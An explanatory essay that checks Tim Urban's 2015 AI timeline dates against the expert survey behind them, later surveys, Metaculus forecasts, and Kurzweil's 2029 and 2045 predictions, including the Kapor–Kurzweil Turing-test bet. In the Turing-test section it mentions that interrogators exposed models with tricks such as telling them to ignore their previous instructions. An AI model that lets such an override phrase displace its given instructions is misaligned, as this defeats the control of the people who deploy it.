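# Tim Urban's 2015 AI timelines compared with later forecasts and progress

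## The essay's dates and the expert survey behind them

*The AI Revolution* (2015), by Tim Urban, is a two-part essay on the future of artificial intelligence, published on his illustrated blog, Wait But Why. Part 1, "The Road to Superintelligence", came out on 22 January 2015, and Part 2, "Our Immortality or Extinction", followed later that month. Urban was an outsider to the field and spent three weeks on the first part. By May, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) wrote in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* that the posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the topic since the futurist Ray Kurzweil's book a decade earlier. At the time, Muehlhauser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe.

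Urban gives dates for two kinds of machine. The essay defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The expert survey Urban relied on uses a different term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for a machine that can practise "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. The essay treats HLMI and AGI as the same thing, although their definitions differ.

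Urban gives 2040 as the date for AGI in both parts of the essay. This was the median, or middle, answer from experts who named the year by which they thought AGI more likely than not. Three other dates appear only in Part 2. Urban worked out a date of 2060 for ASI from the same survey, while Kurzweil predicted 2029 for AGI and 2045 for ASI, along with the wholesale remaking of the world that he calls the singularity. Within two weeks, Jason Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, had reprinted the 2040 figure on another popular blog, with Urban's description of its source as a survey of "hundreds of scientists".

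Part 2 of Urban's Wait But Why essay describes the disagreement among experts before turning to the survey. Kurzweil, Vernor Vinge, the AI scientist Ben Goertzel and Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy expect superintelligence within a few decades. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the psychologist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor thought this group was vastly underestimating the difficulty. Kurzweil's side argues that technology grows exponentially and that people misread the slow early stretch, much as someone in 1985 might have dismissed the internet. The doubters reply that each further step towards intelligence may be exponentially harder than the last, which would cancel out the exponential growth in technology. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a middle position. He thinks superintelligence could come soon or take much longer,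 and that nobody has grounds for certainty. Urban also mentions the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought it more likely that superintelligence would never come.

### What the experts answered

For an overall picture of these opinions, Urban cites a questionnaire that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. A short account appeared in 2014; the full one is in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They emailed 549 people in four groups: attendees of a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI in Oxford in December 2012, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field according to Microsoft's academic search engine. Of these, 170 replied.

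The main question asked for three years: those by which the respondent would put the chance that HLMI existed at 10%, at 50% and at 90%. Respondents were to assume that science would go on "without major negative disruption". For each probability they picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never". A further question told them to suppose that HLMI existed and asked how likely it was that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within 2 years, and within 30. The median answers were these:

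| Group | Replies (people asked) | HLMI: 10% | HLMI: 50% | HLMI: 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 (88) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 (111) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 (250) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 (100) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
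| All | 170 (549) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

Only the largest of the four groups, participants in AGI conferences, has a median of 2040. They supplied 72 of the 170 replies (42%) because they had the highest response rate, at 65%, against 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the view that the field should return to the pursuit of general intelligence. The other three medians fall between 2048 and 2050, and the unweighted average of all four is 2047. Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the even-odds date as "around 2040-2050", and Urban used only the early end of that range. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a summary page that takes its table from Bostrom's 2014 book, mistakenly gives 2040 for the most-cited authors, where the paper has 2050.

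The mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, much later than the median, with a standard deviation of 153 years. Answers could be centuries away but no earlier than 2012, and a few very late answers raise the mean a lot while barely changing the median. The median therefore better represents a typical respondent, though it doesn't show how far into the future the late answers extended.

Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of the medians and the means. This hardly matters at the 50% level, where only 7 people gave that answer. At the 90% level, 28 of the 170 respondents did, so the median of 2075 describes the other 142. Urban told teenage readers that over half of the experts were almost certain that AGI would arrive within the reader's lifetime. Half of 142 is 71, which is 42% of everyone who replied, so the claim is false for the whole sample unless at least 15 more respondents picked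 exactly 2075.

People who consider the question confused are also less likely to answer it. Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". The survey therefore lacked answers from the best-known member of one of the camps Urban describes. Müller and Bostrom tried to measure the problem by picking 28 people who had not replied and pressing them by personal email, which produced three more answers. Those gave no sign that the majority who had not replied expected HLMI later, but three answers are too few to settle much.

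An older poll suggests how much results can depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, the organisers asked when machines would, at the earliest, be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Müller and Bostrom, who report these figures, warn that AI predictions tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, whenever the question is asked. When Urban wrote in January 2015, 2040 was exactly 25 years away. Müller and Bostrom said their own survey was meant to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to make a well-founded prediction.

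Urban backs up the survey with a smaller poll by the author James Barrat, in which 42% of participants expected AGI by 2030, a further 25% by 2050, 20% by 2100, 10% later than that and 2% never. Urban calls the result "pretty similar" to the survey's, and it is. But Barrat polled attendees at Goertzel's annual AGI conference, the same community whose answers moved the larger survey's results towards 2040, so the agreement adds little support.

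### What changed in the retelling

Urban reports the numbers correctly but describes their origin loosely. In Part 2, he writes that Müller and Bostrom asked "hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences". They contacted hundreds of people but counted only 170 replies, and even that total is slightly too high because someone who belonged to two groups received one questionnaire but was counted as a reply in both. Only two of the four groups were conference participants, and they filled in an online form afterwards, more than a year later in the case of Thessaloniki. Not all respondents were AI researchers. Computer science was the home discipline of 107, and 20 came from philosophy.

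The change of term affects the meaning more, because the experts gave years for HLMI and Urban presents them as years for AGI. A machine that did most jobs as well as a typical worker would count as HLMI even if it failed at some intellectual tasks that people can do, but it would then fall short of Urban's AGI. In that respect HLMI is easier to achieve, and the experts might well have named later years for AGI as Urban defines it. In another respect HLMI is harder, because many professions involve manual work, which Urban's definition leaves out. Müller and Bostrom conceded that they should have said whether "most" meant most of the professions that exist or the ones that most people work in.

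In a May 2015 correction, Muehlhauser argued that the most-cited authors' estimate of 2050 was better than the pooled estimate of 2040, because the pooled sample included groups made up mostly of people who were not AI scientists. Muehlhauser added that this was "not a big difference", which seems fair for the AGI date alone. The answers varied by much more than ten years, and 29 replies are a weak basis for choosing between decades. The difference matters more when further years are added to the AGI date to estimate a later one.

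### How Urban arrived at 2060

The 2060 date for superintelligence is Urban's own estimate. Müller and Bostrom didn't ask experts for a date, only how likely superintelligence was to follow within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI. The pooled median answers were 10% and 75%. Urban wanted the gap at which the chance reaches 50%. He says in the Wait But Why essay that, "for ballpark purposes", he supposed the median respondent would have said 20 years, and he added that to 2040.

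Twenty years is a reasonable estimate if probability accumulates evenly. The chance rises from 10% at year 2 to 75% at year 30, or about 2.3 percentage points a year. At that rate, it takes a little over 17 years to go from 10% to 50%, which puts the 50% point at about year 19. But an even rise is an odd assumption, because it means that superintelligence becomes more likely with each year that it fails to appear. If the chance is instead the same every year, given that superintelligence has not yet appeared, then a 75% chance within 30 years puts the 50% point at 15 years, because the chance that it has not appeared halves every 15 years. Fitting the same curve to the other answer, 10% within 2 years, gives about 13 years. On this assumption, Urban's date for superintelligence would have been between 2053 and 2055.

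The estimated date for superintelligence depends much more on the choice of respondents than on the choice of curve. The most-cited authors gave 2050 for HLMI and a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of that, which gives 2080 without interpolation. The straight-line method gives about 2072 for the philosophy and theory group, 2077 for the Greek association and 2055 for the AGI-conference participants. Urban called 2060 the view "right in the center of the world of AI experts", but the dates for three of the four groups were more than a decade later. The gap that Muehlhauser thought minor has doubled to 20 years.

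The method is also mathematically flawed, because the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians. One reason is that the two medians may come from different respondents. For example, three respondents might expect HLMI in 2030, 2040 and 2060, with gaps to superintelligence of 40, 5 and 20 years respectively. Urban's method would add the median gap of 20 years to the median HLMI date of 2040 and give 2060. But the respondents' own dates for superintelligence would be 2070, 2045 and 2080, with a median of 2070. A correct calculation would add each respondent's date and gap before taking the median. Müller and Bostrom put the raw data online, but each person's 50% gap would still be a guess.

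The other reason, which would apply even to a single forecaster, is that waiting times usually have a long tail on the late side. In the survey, the pooled medians run 18 years from the 10% point to the 50% point, and 35 years from there to the 90% point. When one such wait follows another, the tails make the median total wait longer than the sum of the two medians. Suppose the median waits are 25 years to AGI and then 20 years to ASI, and each wait has a constant yearly chance of ending, independent of the other. The medians add up to 45 years, but the median total wait is about 54, which moves the date from 2060 to 2069. Independence is doubtful, though. If HLMI arrives late because the problem is hard at every stage, the second wait is likely to be long too, but it may be short if far more computing power is available by then.

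Urban explained the guesswork behind the dates in the essay, but some of that explanation was lost when the dates were repeated. Urban gave the same two dates, 2040 and 2060, in a later talk at the Wharton School, and Knowledge at Wharton's report on the talk calls both the "median expert prediction". That is accurate for 2040, but the 2060 date was Urban's own calculation.

### Scoring a forecast before its date

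None of the four dates had arrived by December 2026, so a forecast of a 50% chance by 2040 could not yet be judged against the outcome. One earlier date in the survey has passed. The pooled median year for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2022, and that year ended with no machine able to do most human professions. A 10% forecast gave that outcome a 90% chance, so the result counts slightly in favour of these respondents over anyone who had said 50%, and slightly against them compared with anyone who had said 1%. One event cannot show whether 10% was the right number. Testing that would require many 10% forecasts, to see whether about a tenth of them came true.

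The direction in which later forecasts moved is more informative, as long as we know how the date should have moved if forecasters had learned nothing new. If we treat the pooled medians as one person's beliefs, 10 of the 100 points of probability are gone once 2022 passes without HLMI. The new even-odds date is where half of the remaining 90 points are used up, which is the 55% mark of the original forecast. On a straight line between 2040 and 2075, that mark falls in 2044, so the passage of time alone should have made the date about four years later. A move to an earlier date therefore means that forecasters saw something that changed their minds, and even an unchanged date reflects a mild shift in the same direction.

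Such a comparison requires asking similar people the same question again. AI Impacts did this in 2022 and 2023. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports that the median date for HLMI, under AI Impacts' own stricter definition, moved from 2059 to 2047. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives a median of 2050 for a panel called LEAP, but this does not show that experts' forecasts have moved ten years later since Müller and Bostrom's survey. The LEAP question counts AGI as having arrived only when more than half of the panel's members agree that it exists, which could be some time after a machine first meets anyone's definition.

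The posts and Muehlhauser's reply also contain smaller claims with earlier dates. Urban writes that Kurzweil expects advanced nanotechnology by the 2020s, and cites optimistic estimates that scientists could reverse-engineer the brain by 2030. Muehlhauser suspected that approximately zero specialists would endorse either date, and found that the page Urban cited for the first was not about nanotechnology. Muehlhauser also forecast that for at least ten more years, no machine translation system would be as good as a mid-level human translator. That period ended in May 2025, but marking the forecast right or wrong requires deciding which languages and texts count, and who judges. Neither Muehlhauser's forecast nor Urban's 2040 specifies such terms, which forecasters call resolution criteria. A missed nanotechnology date would count against Kurzweil's 2045, which depends on revolutions in biotechnology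 and nanotechnology as well as in AI, but not against the surveyed experts' 2040.

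## What later surveys and Metaculus forecasters predicted

In the many surveys and forecasts made since 2015, the date by which machines have a 50% chance of matching people ranges from 2026 to 2164. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI conferences since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members are AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later, and it combines the entries into a community forecast. The table also includes a survey by the website AI Digest, whose results the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed.

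| Asked in | Group | Respondents | What has to exist | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's four groups | 170 | Machines as good as a typical person at most professions | 2040 |
| 2016 | Authors at two AI conferences | 352 | Unaided machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2061 |
| 2022 | Authors at two AI conferences | 738 | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 1,714 | As in 2016 | 2047 |
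| 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 774 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2116 |
| 2025 | AI Digest's forecasters | 421 | As in 2016 | 2030 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | At least 264, with superforecasters | AGI, by agreement of most panellists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | See above | AGI, by agreement of most panellists | 2047, if before 2100 |
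| Early 2020 | Metaculus | About 20 | "Weakly general" AI | 2050 |
| 2023 | Metaculus | 747 | "Weakly general" AI | January 2026 |
| March 2026 | Metaculus | – | "Weakly general" AI | April 2028 |
| 2023 | Metaculus | – | "General" AI, with robotics | October 2031 |

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts uses the same term as Müller and Bostrom, HLMI, but for a much more capable machine. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines it as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge whether such machines were feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them. Because this bar is so much higher, the 21-year gap between 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey and 2061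 in the first AI Impacts survey doesn't show that experts had become more pessimistic.

The later surveys are easier to compare because AI Impacts kept the wording almost unchanged. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date moved one year earlier, to 2060 (or 2059, in the AI Impacts summary cited above). Over the next year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Grace and colleagues had also expanded their invitations from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the others, so this doesn't explain the shift.

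The form of the question also made a large difference. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance of HLMI arriving within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the date for a 50% chance was 2040 with the first form and 2057 with the second. Müller and Bostrom's survey, the source of Urban's date, had used only the first form. Asked in that form, AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave the same date as respondents had in 2012–13, but for a considerably more capable machine.

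The published 2047 date combines answers from both forms. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Very late answers therefore move this date later than they would move a median, such as Müller and Bostrom's 2040. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

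The date of 2116 comes from a different random part of the same 2023 sample. These 774 people estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 found a similar gap, with dates of 2136 and 2164 for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates differ. They note that the people asked about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had thought of a job likely to be among the last to be automated. That may have brought difficult cases to mind. Quoting only 2047 as the opinion of AI researchers leaves out the later answer to nearly the same question.

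AI Impacts also asked what would follow HLMI, so its surveys can be used to update Urban's 2060 date for superintelligence. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of HLMI, and 60% within 30 years. A straight line between those points reaches 50% after about 24 years, or around 2071. In 2016 the 30-year answer was 50%, which gives 2091. Both dates have the same flaws as Urban's because they add medians together, but the estimate moved earlier between the two surveys, as the HLMI date did.

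Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing each task moved earlier by an average of one year, compared with 13 years for HLMI. Of the 18 tasks also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. The large shift in the HLMI date therefore had little to do with what researchers expected AI to do in the next few years.

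AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

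### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP's AGI question, which panellists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. This definition excludes manual work, which HLMI includes, but falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay the date.

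The forecast year is the one in which most panellists would agree that such a system exists, assuming that they do so before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the experts' conditional forecast was 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To compare these figures with Urban's 2040, we have to multiply them by 0.8, which gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional forecast is 62.5%. These figures are rough because they combine medians of separate answers, but they put the LEAP experts' date well after Urban's.

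The panel had no earlier AGI date for comparison, but its members had rated how much AI would matter by 2040 twice, in mid-2025 and again in this wave. They used a ten-level scale on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, average ratings rose modestly over the nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

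### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus hosts separate questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, weakly general AI must be a single system that can do things a typical college graduate finds easy. It must solve the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, from a picture and without explicit training. It must also explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult 1980s video game, and be able to explain how it works.

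The question on "general" AI adds requirements for expertise in many fields and for passing a two-hour Turing test, in which a judge who isn't limited to text tries to expose the machine. In a robotics test, the system must also assemble a model car from instructions or after a demonstration. Skill at office work wouldn't satisfy the robotics test, so a system could count as AGI for LEAP and still fail on Metaculus.

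Both dates moved much earlier as language models improved. In early 2020, about 20 Metaculus forecasters put weakly general AI in 2050. By 2022 the community had moved the date to October 2042, and in 2023, 747 forecasters put it in January 2026. In the same year, the date for general AI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031. AI Impacts' respondents also moved their forecasts earlier over that period, but by about half as much.

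January 2026 passed without the question resolving, and in March 2026 the Metaculus community expected weakly general AI in April 2028. The earlier forecast allowed for a later arrival, so one missed date doesn't count much against it. But after almost three years of rapid progress, the expected date was still more than two years away, which suggests that forecasters had misjudged either the technology or the criteria.

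The criteria seem the more likely explanation, because Todd's scoring shows that most people's forecasts of measured abilities were too low over much of the same period. A capable model can fail to count because nobody has run the required tests in the required way, and AI companies have little commercial reason to test their models on Montezuma's Revenge. Metaculus forecasters therefore have to predict whether someone will run a qualifying test as well as whether a model could pass it. The SAT condition poses another problem, because models trained on much of the internet have probably seen many SAT papers.

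### Specialist forecasts in late 2026

The earliest predicted dates come from the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to it saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. By August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected the shortest timelines in the group, gave even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers and dismiss all its human ones than employ the best human researchers without AI.

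Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. The biggest influence on their forecasts was an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. From this they worked out that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

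Their other methods give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, so the forecast doesn't depend on a single curve, but it does depend heavily on METR's figure. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They changed their forecast so much on one new estimate that they may well have to change it again, in either direction.

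On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. This is a lower bar, since Legg uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, without necessarily being better than every expert. Two days later, in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

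### Who was right in the short run

Nobody can score these dates yet, but some of the same people also made forecasts for 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI checked the AI Digest survey against what had happened by the end of 2025. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, scored superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and Todd's own predictions in October 2026. Some of the results were these:

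| Forecast | Group | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2025 | AI Digest's forecasters | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults), end of 2025 | AI Digest's forecasters | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests), end of 2025 | AI Digest's forecasters | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest's forecasters | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
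| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Longest software task done with 80% success, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

AI Digest's forecasters were close on most benchmarks but greatly underestimated revenue. Most had some background in AI, usually of five years or less, and expected HLMI soon, so overestimates would have been unsurprising. They did overestimate public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would call technology the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts is little evidence of whose long-range date to trust.

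Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had overestimated it slightly. What they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most LEAP panellists' forecasts. Models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

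AI's progress in maths surprised nearly everyone, including Todd, who had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize ones by the end of 2027. One exception was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had predicted it in July 2025. Gary Marcus, one of the doubters in Urban's essay, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Some of the misses share a cause. Todd explains that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and that in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last. Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but progress stayed on the faster one. Anyone who forecast the same way would have been too low on many measures because of that one misjudgement. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP. That is relevant to a date like LEAP's, which depends on commercial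 systems outperforming professionals in every non-physical occupation.

### Where the spread comes from

The widest gaps come from how the questions were worded. AI Impacts assigned its questions at random, so differences between respondents can't explain the 69-year gap between the 2023 dates for tasks and for occupations, or the 17-year gap between the two forms of the HLMI question. LEAP's experts and superforecasters, who answered the same question in the same month, were only three years apart.

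Who answers a survey matters more when respondents select themselves. AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and social media, and half of its forecasters expected HLMI by 2030. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 had said 2047 under the same definition, though some of the difference must reflect later progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

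At least one bias in AI Impacts' 2023 survey runs the other way, toward later dates. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted took part, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that people who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply and tended to expect HLMI sooner. A representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

In 2025, LEAP's experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. Differing definitions can't explain much of that gap, because the problems are precisely stated and everyone answered the same question. The higher forecast looks much better after September 2026.

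Erdil and the AI Futures Project differ in their forecasts as well as their terms. Lifland and colleagues give AI that outperforms top experts a 35–65% chance before 2028, while Erdil gives a similar outcome about a 20% chance, even allowing an extra year. Epoch AI traces an earlier version of this dispute to disagreement over what benchmarks measure. Erdil could accept that scores would rise quickly and still expect full automation to take decades, because high scores on tidy, checkable tasks may be weak evidence of ability to do the rest of the work. Even so, Erdil's median date for a machine that could replace people is now 2040, a comparatively cautious forecast as of late 2026. Urban gave the same year as the mainstream date for a machine that could match people.

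## Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045 dates against AI capabilities since GPT-3

Kurzweil has forecast human-level AI for 2029 since 1999 and the singularity for 2045 since 2005, while surveyed experts have moved their dates by a decade or more. Urban presented Kurzweil's dates as only a little more ambitious than the 2040 and 2060 drawn from the expert survey. They are 11 and 15 years earlier than those dates, and 21 and 35 years earlier than the dates for the survey's most-cited authors.

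Kurzweil restated both dates in June 2024, in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a radio interview about his new book. He said that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test and be able to do anything a human can do. He thought this would probably happen sooner but saw no reason to change the forecast. He based the date on a graph of how much computing a dollar buys, estimating that matching a person takes about a trillion calculations per second and that the graph would reach that level in 2029. In TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, another interview, he says AGI must match "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time", a higher bar that a machine could easily reach years after the first.

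The meaning of 2045 is even less settled. Kurzweil originally calculated it as the year when newly made hardware would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he gives no clear reason why anything should happen at that multiple, or why the changes he expects in the early 2030s wouldn't already be disruptive enough. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, Kurzweil describes 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI". He described it to Science Friday as a wireless link between brain and cloud that would let people think with far more than their biological brains. People could lose control of AI without such a link, so a forecaster would need to know which event counts.

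By late 2026, Kurzweil was also describing the merger more loosely. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says people have already put language and purpose inside a machine, and that this is a way of "expanding who we are". On that reading, the merger has begun and requires no implant. Kurzweil also advises Subsense, a brain-computer interface company, so he has a professional interest in a more literal merger of brain and machine.

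### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil's 2029 date has written terms because he bet on it. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, one of the doubters in Urban's essay, predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) set the stakes at $20,000 in *Bet 1*, with the money going to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is which.

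Turing left most details of his test open, so Kurzweil (2002) supplied them in *A wager on the Turing test*. A committee with one member from each side of the bet and a neutral third member chooses three judges and three people the judges don't know, who compete against the machine. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a machine does both before the end of 2029.

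With so few judges, luck could matter a lot. If a machine imitated people so perfectly that the judges could only rank the candidates at random, it would pass the ranking test not much more than half the time. The rules also require at least three trials in each session but don't specify how many the machine must pass.

The bet was still open in December 2026. Kurzweil declined to claim victory in 2014, when the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test (Business Insider, *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet*, 2014). Barnett (2020) put the bet to Metaculus forecasters in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and 525 of them gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. The median date on a related question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was May 2029, which implies only a little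 over a 50% chance before 2030, so forecasters seem to consider the bet's terms easier to meet.

The experiment most often cited in Kurzweil's favour used much shorter conversations. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen 2026, first released in 2025), each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time and then said which was the person, so guessing would be right half the time. In 1,023 games of up to five minutes, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With simpler instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, they were picked 36% and 38% of the time. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the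 time, so they weren't just guessing.

Jones and Bergen then ran 396 games of 15 minutes each. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the person 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

| | Kapor–Kurzweil bet | Jones and Bergen's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation | 2 hours with each candidate | 5 minutes, then 15 in a repeat |
| Judges | 3, chosen by a committee | 489 students and paid online workers |
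| People competing with the machine | 3 | 1 |
| Decision | Call each candidate human or machine, and rank all four | Pick the human |
| To pass | Convince two judges, and rank at least level with two people | Interrogators do no better than chance |

These results don't win the bet, and it is hard to know how well they would hold up over two hours. LLaMa's rate among online workers fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, but that could easily be chance. The choice of judges may matter more. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the short games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a trick such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. A committee trying to make the test hard could choose judges who knew this. Jones and Bergen suggest expert interrogators and hour-long tests as future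 work.

Winning the bet wouldn't prove that a machine had human-level intelligence, although Kurzweil treats the two as going together. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the Turing test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", because the models succeeded by making mistakes as people do. A far more capable machine could fail the test by showing more knowledge than a person would have.

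### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Urban told readers that Kurzweil had "a pretty good record" of predictions coming true, and linked to an article that put his accuracy at 86%. As Muehlhauser pointed out, that figure came from Kurzweil's own 2010 grading of 147 predictions about 2009. Of the 108 that came from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil rated 89 (82%) "entirely correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

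Independent graders were much less generous. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale. They rated slightly under a third true, about a third false, and the rest somewhere between. Armstrong later repeated this for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who judged more than half the statements plainly false. Some of the worst predictions concerned virtual reality, such as that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images.

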